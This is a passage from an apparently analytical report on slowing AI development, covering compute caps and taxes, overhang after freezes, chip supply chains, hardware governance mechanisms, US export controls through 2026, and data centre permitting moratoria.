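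Together, the two models imply a fairly demanding test for international restraint. Governments must share a belief in the danger and have inspections good enough to support the agreement for as long as it is supposed to last. Restrictions on chips have a clear advantage over restrictions on research because inspectors can count the chips, while governments can't easily check whether a rival has stopped looking for better methods.

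### Side effects and ways back

A restriction gives power to whoever runs it. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading AI chips and release them at a pace they considered safe. Chip makers would still have a reason to build factories because they would receive the market price, but a few officials could decide how fast a whole field moved and who could take part. Monitoring is risky too, because reports on large computing projects can leak trade secrets. A remote off-switch in every chip would be a tempting target for hackers.

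Carlsmith is less worried about domestic regulators, since the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building any. International approval is harder. Inspectors would have to study a company's methods before allowing it to build a stronger model, and each government would fear that the inspectors might pass those methods to a rival. Countries could respond by sharing everything, by joining a single project or by letting one country enforce the rules on the rest. The last two options could give one group extraordinary power, which is Carlsmith's main worry about restraint. A restriction that makes democracies lose their lead could also help an authoritarian government gain that power.

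Delay has a downside even if everybody obeys the rules fairly. If safe AI could prevent diseases, wars or engineered pandemics, waiting for it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Carlsmith estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or the lives of people alive now. That threshold is easy to meet in the first few years of useful safety research, but much harder to meet in a long pause during which researchers learn little.

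A restriction is reversible if officials can loosen, tighten or end it when they find they were wrong. A quota on chip production isn't reversible in practice, because manufacturers would build fewer factories under it. Factories take years to build, so supply would stay low long after the quota ended. Taxes and licences are easier to change, at least in principle. Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year, partly because compute thresholds go out of date as methods improve. Delaying a restriction can also have irreversible effects, for instance if a company publishes a dangerous model's weights in the meantime.

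### Caps, taxes and conditional rules

A government that has found a suitable input can cap it, tax it or attach conditions to its use. Calero favors caps when harm jumps once AI passes some level, and taxes when harm grows smoothly.

Suppose officials want a company to use no more than 100 units of research compute, and they set a tax they expect to achieve this. The tax is too low, and the company uses 120. If each unit adds the same small harm, the mistake increases the harm by a fifth. If 110 units are enough to build a system that nobody can control, the mistake is a catastrophe, and a cap of 100 would have been much safer.

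Caps can go wrong in the opposite way if officials set them too low. Officials know how much compute a cap allows but not what the lost compute was worth, so they might badly damage an industry. A tax limits the cost to industry more predictably, lets the most valuable work continue, and raises money for preparation. But a tax restrains companies less as they become willing to pay more, and the work they value most may be the most dangerous. For example, a company close to automating its own research might pay almost any tax.

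Conditional rules restrict work only once there is evidence that a restriction is needed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes naming the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and setting a threshold for each. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff towards new applications of AI, or towards safety and society's resilience. Such rules require people to agree in advance on what the evidence would look like, and Calero doubts that people can do this for risks such as a loss of control over AI. Experts disagree about both the danger and what would count as enough protection.

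Gan's work on risk ceilings shows that these rules also differ in how predictable the delay is. A limit on monthly risk makes the delay uncertain, because companies must wait longer if safety research turns out to be slow. Fixed limits on how companies divide their compute make the delay predictable but leave the risk uncertain. In one of Gan's examples, such limits stretch an 18-month period of development to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing in that time, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with dangerous models. A government that can't measure risk would have to rely on limits on things it can measure, and it should check whether the extra time is improving safety.

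### What happens when a restriction ends

While a government restricts one input, the others can keep improving. This creates an overhang, unused potential that lets companies move faster once the restriction ends.

The effect is easiest to see with "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the gains from better methods. Suppose it grows 12-fold a year, with chips and spending contributing a factor of 4 and methods a factor of 3. The factor of 4 is illustrative, but it lies between two Epoch AI estimates of growth, fivefold a year for the compute used to train frontier language models and 2.5-fold a year for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter.

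Now suppose a government bans training runs larger than today's for six months. Without the ban, effective compute would have grown by √12, or about 3.46 times. The delay that remains afterwards depends on what companies could accumulate in the meantime:

| What kept accumulating | Largest possible run when the freeze ends (today = 1) | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, spending and methods | 3.46 | none |
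| Chips and spending only | 2 | 2.7 months |
| Methods only | 1.73 | 3.3 months |
| Nothing | 1 | 6 months |

If only methods improved during the freeze, companies would end it a factor of 2 short of where they would otherwise have been. At 12-fold annual growth, they would reach that level in 12 × ln 2 / ln 12, or about 3.3 months. With methods improving 16- to 60-fold a year, as in MIRI's estimate, they would need only 1.5 to 2 months. If everything accumulated, companies could go straight to the model they would have been building anyway, skipping the smaller ones that would normally have come first. The freeze would have delayed some models during those six months, but it would cause no further delay once it ended.

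The calculation probably overestimates the rebound. Companies learn from each large training run, so a run with 10^28 operations goes better if they have already done one with 10^27, as AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out. A freeze would deprive them of that experience. A restriction lasting years might also reduce demand for chips, and manufacturers would then improve them more slowly.

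There is also little historical evidence for a strong rebound. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for similar cases and found that they were uncommon. Land speed records partly fit the pattern, and the US navy between the world wars may be a similar case. AI could still be an exception, because companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers during a freeze on training. For most other technologies, the inputs to development have no comparable second use when development stops. A short freeze would probably cause some lasting delay, but policymakers shouldn't assume that six months of restriction would delay development by a full six months.

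### Gradual restraint near the danger

Calero proposes to address overhang by slowing development when the extra time is most useful. The idea depends on a "critical window", a range of capabilities close enough to the danger for researchers to study it but not yet so advanced that disaster is likely. Safety researchers can do more in this window because the models they have resemble the dangerous ones and can help with the research.

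Suppose the window runs from 12 to 144 times today's effective compute. At 12-fold annual growth, companies would enter it in a year and leave it a year later. A six-month freeze today would still leave them only one year in the window if the inputs to effective compute kept accumulating during the freeze. If a government instead limited growth to 3.46-fold a year once companies entered the window, they would spend two years there.

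A two-year pause at the start of the window would keep companies in it just as long as the gradual limit would. But researchers would spend those two years studying only the weakest models in the window, and companies could then jump 144-fold, compared with 12-fold at the end of the gradual limit. The smaller overhang also makes the gradual limit easier to enforce, since fewer outsiders can afford to exceed it and a cheat has less to gain.

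Inspectors can't measure effective compute directly, so Calero proposes three restrictions on things they might be able to measure. Each company would face a hard cap on its yearly research compute, a tax that rose as it approached the cap, and a separate cap on any single training run. The government could tighten or loosen all three as evidence came in, and it would raise the research cap for companies that argued convincingly that they could manage faster progress safely. Calero would also tax the use of the most capable models if they were putting people out of work too quickly. That tax couldn't be very high, because customers could switch to open-weight models.

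Calero focuses on research compute because final training runs use only a small share of compute, and a limit on those runs alone would leave companies free to search for better methods. Calero's proposal is therefore stronger than a training limit on the tests for substitution and overhang, but weaker on detectability and leakage, because companies spread their research over thousands of smaller jobs and can disguise some of them. It would also constrain the leaders before their rivals, so it needs either an international agreement or a leader with time to spare.

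Calero accepts that a complete pause would sometimes be better than slowing down. Harm might come so suddenly that any further step is too dangerous, or there might be no warning signs that companies are getting close to it. Researchers might also need more time than a slowdown would provide, or gain little from working with stronger models.

### The case for acting earlier

Waiting for the critical window works only if somebody recognises it in time. Officials might notice the danger only after companies have passed the window, and would then have to create inspections, legal powers and international agreements in a hurry. Strong models can also do harm while people are still studying them, for example if thieves steal the weights. Carlsmith adds that AI may make biological attacks easier as it spreads. If defences don't keep up, people would be exposed to that danger throughout a late pause,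 which is a reason to pause sooner.

Acting early is also better in Gan's model of timing, which covers the 18 months between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts in nearly every field. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's assumption that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the beginning, with research compute moved to safety, cuts this to 15%, because the knowledge gained protects every later AI model. By about month 16, waiting another month with the usual safety effort increases the risk, because dangerous AI models are already in use and most of the steps that new knowledge could have made safer are over.

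Safety research may become more productive as models improve, which is Calero's main reason for waiting. Gan tested this by assuming that the productivity of safety research would triple over the 18 months, and the best time to pause was still the beginning. The best time changed appreciably, to about month 9, only when Gan also assumed that half of the early knowledge would become obsolete. Even then, waiting until month 9 lowered the probability of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points more than pausing at once.

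The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Gan's "beginning" is a time when AI can already do much of the work of AI research, which may well be inside Calero's critical window. The model therefore supports restraint early in the dangerous period but provides little evidence about a pause years before it. A country that uses up its lead on such an early pause may also have none left when the danger is close.

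The case for preparing restrictions early is stronger than the case for imposing them early. Governments can count chips, require companies to report their research compute and write the legal powers for a cap without slowing anyone down much. A government that has done none of this might have time to impose only a crude freeze. Calero sees a danger even in preparation, since a government that has the power to slow AI may use it when another tool would work better. Clear conditions for using the power and an expiry date would reduce that danger.

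## Chips and their supply chain

Governments can find, count and withhold chips more easily than any other input to AI, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China has received only about a tenth of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, yet its best public models trail the best American ones by months rather than years.

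### From lithography machine to cloud

To make advanced chips, factories use lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan dominated production of the most advanced processors in 2023, and that its only rivals were Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make even chips with features just below 14 nanometres, which are much easier to produce.

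An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and sits beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. A packaging plant then joins the processor and the memory into one unit. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's estimates.

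Most companies that design AI chips own no factories. Nvidia is the largest of these designers. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom. Broadcom recently doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in one quarter, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install chips in data centres and rent them out.

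About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In the first half of 2026, the American share rose to 78%. China has about 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Epoch AI bases these estimates mainly on customs records, which show where a chip arrived but not who uses it. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, for example, probably count as Malaysia's.

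Restricting the stages with the fewest companies is a good way to stop a country from building its own supply, but it works slowly. Withholding a lithography machine reduces the number of chips made years later and does not affect the chips already in data centres. A cloud company can suspend a customer within minutes, but the customer may find another provider the same day.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

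Sastry and colleagues describe three things a government can do with control over compute. It can see who is building powerful AI (visibility), influence who gets to build what (allocation), and stop people from breaking the rules (enforcement).

To see who owns and uses advanced chips, a government could require cloud companies and developers to report large training runs, or join an international registry that records the owner of every advanced chip. Ansari points out that cloud companies already track how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they need those figures for billing. But each company sees only its own customers, so a developer could hide a large training run by splitting it among several companies. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, training the language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, and its developers could in theory have split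 the work into 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

Governments can allocate chips through subsidies as well as restrictions. A government could give chips to safety researchers, pool them with other countries' chips in a joint project, or limit the total supply to slow the whole field. Export controls also allocate chips. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so Nvidia can probably sell elsewhere the chips it can't sell in China. Export controls can therefore deny computing power to one country without slowing AI development worldwide.

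Enforcement today mostly means refusing a sale, closing a cloud account or punishing a company afterwards. Sastry and colleagues also discuss building enforcement into the chips. For example, manufacturers could limit the connections between chips so that nobody can combine them into a large cluster, or design chips to start a large training run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these powers, if any, would be desirable.

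### Which hardware mechanisms exist

Policy proposals often treat such mechanisms as if engineers could simply switch them on. Ansari reviewed the engineering literature and rated 20 of them by how close they are to use. Some appear at more than one level because a basic version is ready and a tamper-resistant one isn't. The main ones are:

| Readiness | Monitoring | Checking claims | Enforcement |
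|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power readings, trade data | Physical inspections | Closing cloud accounts, export controls, legal reporting duties |
| Needs engineering | Chip registry, customer identity checks, locating chips by signal delay | Remote checks using security features already on sale | Limits on cluster size, broader controls on chipmaking |
| Needs research | Operation counters on the chip | Cryptographic proof of what a training run did | Off-switches and licences built into the chip |
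| Speculative | None | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Connection limits built into the chip |

Most current tools work best when the chips' owner cooperates. For instance, software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. An international treaty would need tools that work against an uncooperative government, and those are mostly still in research.

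Locating chips is one of the more practical ideas. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that whoever answered is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A few dozen servers could cover the world, and setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. The weak point is the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else.

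Counting operations on the chip is harder. In one design, thousands of small security circuits each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out unless a regulator renews it. Each circuit needs up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use up to 400 million, only 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. However, no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a mechanism, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If development began in 2026, the mechanism would become widespread between 2031 and 2034.

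The rapid growth in the world's stock of AI chips would help a scheme to give every new chip a counter. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts that growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips without a counter would fall to 30% of capacity after a year and 9% after two. But that 9% would equal all the AI computing power in the world when the scheme began, and a government that wanted to cheat could keep its old chips.

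Scher and Thiergart offer two ways around this problem. Engineers could attach a secure processor to existing chips, and one version might take less than two years to design and test. Inspectors could also visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, which requires permission but no new technology. The inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on searching for secret data centres. That seems sensible, because just over 60 very large data centres, including some still under construction, have capacity equal to only about 27% of the AI computing power in use, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

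No chip can resist every attack by a government with its own semiconductor laboratory, but Ansari argues that chips don't need to. Opening and editing chips one at a time is slow, so a country would struggle to alter thousands of them this way without leaving evidence for inspectors. A more serious danger is that a government could insert a hidden flaw at the factory that compromises a whole production run.

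Hardware mechanisms also depend on chipmaking staying concentrated. If China or anyone else builds an independent supply chain before the mechanisms are ready, a small group of manufacturers will no longer be able to install them everywhere. The experts Ansari cites disagree about how soon that could happen. Some think China is years or decades from independence, while others report that Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs.

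### US export controls, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections to other chips, and DeepSeek used H800s to train its V3 model. BIS extended the restrictions to the H800 in October 2023.

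The policy then became less consistent. In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it. The administration also restricted sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the period since 2022 as one of expanding controls, "albeit in fits and starts".

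For most of this time the controls focused on where chips were shipped, so a Chinese company could get around them by renting chips in another country. BIS (2026) says the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through remote access to data centres in third countries.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, they would take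 a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the amount at which the EU's extra duties begin. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power for serious research, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters now need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on. An exception covers companies with American headquarters. The rule gives factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer isn't a restricted one. It also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on weights.

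The limit may leave a gap because it applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones that share work and data. In theory, a company could rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres. Training methods that need little communication have made this more useful. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes. Frontier models are far larger, and it isn't clear whether these methods can work at that scale. It also isn't clear whether data centres would count as linked if only the customer connected them.

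### Smuggling, rented chips and Chinese substitutes

Some restricted chips reach China through third countries. An assessment that Ansari cites calls this smuggling relatively small and the controls "mostly successful" at stopping the spread of the best chips. Customs data can expose some of the routes, but any estimate of the total is uncertain because smugglers hide their sales.

Renting may have mattered more, since it let companies use the best chips without smuggling them. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, reportedly used Nvidia chips that another company operated for it in Johor, Malaysia (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases, but people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that it expects this to grow to a year or more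 if it loses all access to computing power abroad. That is good evidence that Moonshot relied on rented chips, but it is only a forecast from unnamed people, at a time when Chinese companies have reason to complain about the new rule.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but the launch may slip into 2027. One of the newspaper's sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and expected the chip rule to lengthen it. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three to four times its size. If so, better methods are making up for some of the missing chips.

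Early evidence fits the idea that the rule moves computing power around without reducing it. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour, and Asian data centres have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. One month of prices could reflect many other things. But if American companies take over the capacity, the rule will slow Chinese developers and slightly help the leading developers. That may be a good outcome if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from a particular government, but it would do almost nothing to slow AI development everywhere.

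### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so people often use the lag of open-weight models to judge the export controls. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Raschka also gives the lag on the day of release for several important models:

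| Model | Company | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 days |

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where it may matter more for safety. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 is still dangerous. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. The lag gives defenders about six months to prepare before anyone can download a model with abilities that only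 closed models used to have.

Estimates of the general lag differ because they use different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) showed in June that the lag on one popular index had been shrinking since 2024, and that a straight line through the data reached zero on about 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't believe this projection, because the average lag over 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that any fixed set of tests will mislead over long periods, since people design each test around the abilities of models at the time.

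These figures can't show how well the export controls work. Amazon can buy all the advanced chips it can afford, but its best open-weight model was 84 days further behind than Moonshot's. Whether and when a company publishes its weights affects the lag as much as its supply of chips does. Both Chinese and American companies may also have better models that they haven't released.

The gap also depends on the timing of releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, simply because 29 days had passed. If Moonshot always launched about two months behind and released a model every six months, its latest model would be five months behind on average. With a year between releases and the same lag at launch, the average would be eight months.

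Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls. A rough calculation assumes that training compute and better methods account for all progress, at fifteenfold a year. A company with a seventh of the leader's compute, about the ratio of China's share to America's, would then be about nine months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also suggests that Chinese models may fall behind by nine months at most. The measured lag is much shorter, at three to five months. Chinese developers have probably made up some of the difference by renting chips abroad, distilling American models and concentrating their compute in a few companies.

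If that explanation is right, the lag should grow in 2027 now that the United States has restricted renting chips and American companies have made distillation harder. It will be difficult to tell which measure caused the change, because the government and the companies tightened access at the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes. Comparing Chinese companies that relied heavily on foreign data centres with those that mostly used chips at home would help. If only the first group falls further behind, the rental restriction is the more likely cause.

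### How fast do compute thresholds erode?

If a dangerous model needs g times the compute that a threshold permits today, and better methods reduce that requirement by a factor of r each year, developers can build it within the limit after ln(g)/ln(r) years:

| Compute needed today | Falls 3-fold a year | Falls 16-fold a year | Falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 2.1 years | 10 months | 7 months |
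| 100 times the limit | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times the limit | 6.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language model pre-training by Ho and colleagues, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites it as the current pace. The other two rates are the ends of the range that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated for catching up with an existing capability.

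The lower rate is more realistic if every country observes the same limit, since there would be no leader to copy. Export controls leave the American companies free to advance, so Chinese developers can make catch-up progress at closer to the higher rates. Safeguards against distillation may therefore keep chip controls effective for longer by removing one of the cheapest ways to catch up.

Regulators can lower a threshold as methods improve, but each tenfold cut offsets only 2.1 years of improvement at the lower rate of threefold a year, or seven months at the higher rate. After three years at the lower rate, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 to cover the same capability. A cluster of 760 H100s that needed over a year to reach the old threshold would reach the new one in two weeks. Each cut also affects more people, and at this level a regulator would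 have to oversee many ordinary companies and universities.

Some experts favor raising the threshold instead. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 operations, because frontier training runs keep growing and a fixed number covers more and more models. That makes sense if the purpose is to supervise only the leading companies, but catching every model with a given dangerous ability requires lowering the number. A single threshold can't do both for long, so a government that wants both will need to test what models can do as well as count the operations used to train them.

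Developers can get around even an up-to-date compute threshold. They can fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. They can also train a model above the threshold, never release it, and distil its abilities into a smaller one below the threshold. Using more compute when the smaller model runs can then improve its results further without adding to its training total.

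### Would a cap on compute stop new methods?

A cap would last longer if it also slowed the discovery of better methods. To test whether it would, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, looked at 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it and estimated the combined speed of the chips involved.

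Many important ideas needed very little computation. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on eight chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check the result without training a model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a way of dividing training across a large cluster, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A cap of eight H100s would have blocked it, even though a cap on total operations would have allowed it.

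Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. Limiting researchers to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out about half, as would limiting them to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of methods dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

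The amount of compute that innovations require is rising. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so falling prices account for only part of the growth. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That is slightly more than the new US rule lets a data centre provide to Chinese companies without a licence, so the rule could begin to affect research as well as large training runs.

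In some ways, the study probably understates how much a cap would have hindered researchers. It leaves out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and much of the later work needed to show that an idea works at full scale. It also covers only published methods in open-weight models, although the companies with the most compute keep many of their methods secret. But researchers under a cap would have saved compute, for example by running smaller experiments or stopping weak ones early, so some of the innovations that exceeded the cap might have fitted under it.

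A larger problem is that Barnett gives every innovation equal weight, however useful it was. The half that a cap would have blocked might account for most of the progress or very little of it. None of these caps would have blocked the transformer, but much of its advantage appears only in large models, so researchers with eight H100s could have invented it without finding out how valuable it was.

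## Data centres, electricity and local permits

AI chips need a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. National governments control chip exports, but town councils, counties, utilities and state regulators decide whether a company may build one. In 2026, hundreds of these bodies began to refuse or postpone approval, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

### What a site needs and who approves it

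A developer usually looks for a large plot near high-voltage power lines and fibre-optic cables. The data centre also needs a way to remove heat, which often means evaporating large amounts of water. Most sites have diesel generators for power cuts, and some have their own gas plants, so the developer needs air pollution permits too. The times below are rough and vary widely from place to place.

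| Need | Who usually decides | Rough time in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | City or county | A few months to more than a year |
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator, under state regulators | One year to several, longest where the area needs new lines or power plants |
| Water supply | City or water district | Months, or years if the site needs new pipes |
| Air and water permits | State environmental agency | Weeks for a standard permit, a year or more for a large gas plant |

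In Texas, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the main grid, and the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality issues air and water permits. *Abbott slaps halt on Texas data center permits* (Lee, 2026) describes how developers began choosing remote sites outside city limits. Texas counties have little power over land use there, so the state's approvals matter more.

Many of these steps overlap, so a pause on one permit delays a project only if the project was waiting for it. For example, a developer might need one year for permits, two more for construction and four for a grid connection. A one-year pause on permits would not change the opening date, because the building would still be ready when the grid connection was. If the grid connection took only two years, the same pause would delay the opening by a year. Developers who build gas plants to avoid the wait for the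 grid are therefore more likely to be delayed by a pause on air permits.

### The restrictions of 2026

On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause on data centre permits. The pause lasts up to a year and covers facilities that draw 50 megawatts or more, while the state writes rules to protect the grid, the environment and people's electricity bills (Jackson and Bernard, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). By early September, only New York and Texas had full statewide blocks, but at least 15 states had bills to impose one (Heatmap News, *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause*, 2026). New Hampshire's Republican governor and Arizona's Democratic attorney general both supported a pause.

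Cities and counties acted faster than states. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres. Most of the moratoria are temporary, but their length varies widely. Memphis chose a 135-day pause after an 18-month proposal failed on a tied vote, while Independence County in Arkansas stopped construction through 2031. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

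Voters supported the restrictions when councils or petitioners put them on the ballot. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026), citing the election website Ballotpedia, reports that voters favoured tighter controls in 46 of 47 local measures decided by 4 November. In some cases, voters did this by rejecting proposals that would have encouraged development. Places that hold such votes probably have unusually strong opposition, so the results are a poor guide to national opinion.

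Polls show majority opposition to local data centres. In an August survey of 1,200 registered Texas voters, reported in Newsweek's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026), 57% opposed a data centre in their community and 30% supported one. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a similar national figure. These polls measure opposition to nearby data centres, which people who use AI every day may share.

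### What happened in Texas

In November 2025, Texas governor Greg Abbott called the state "the epicenter of AI development". On 3 August 2026, he stopped approvals of new grid connections for data centres until regulators had audited every data centre that wanted one. Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, power use and water use, among other things, according to ABC13 Houston's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026) adds ownership to the list and reports that Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres on 21 September.

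The pause quickly gave the state some bargaining power. A week after the August order, a growing group of operators had committed to the governor's standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). The research firm BNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

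Governor Abbott's August pause on data centre approvals was hard to enforce. About 300 large projects faced possible delays, but the order did not cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Two campaign groups then found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*, 2026). The environmental agency suspended the permits it had cleared, shut down its automatic filing system and made companies apply on paper.

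The halt on environmental permits lasted less than eight weeks. On 13 November, Governor Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on the projects' effects on communities, and the agency resumed its reviews. *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that ERCOT had received answers from 93% of 465 projects and planned to present its findings on 10 December. By then Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to stop new permits until the legislature passed new laws. Developers therefore face a second pause of unknown length, which may discourage them more than the first.

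### How much did opposition stop?

Estimates of the effect differ widely, partly because some include delays and others count only cancellations. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) and *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) give figures for the first two quarters of 2026. For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a count by the research firm Relae, and *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) gives a much higher one.

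| Period in 2026 | Reported by | Projects | Value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Stan | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
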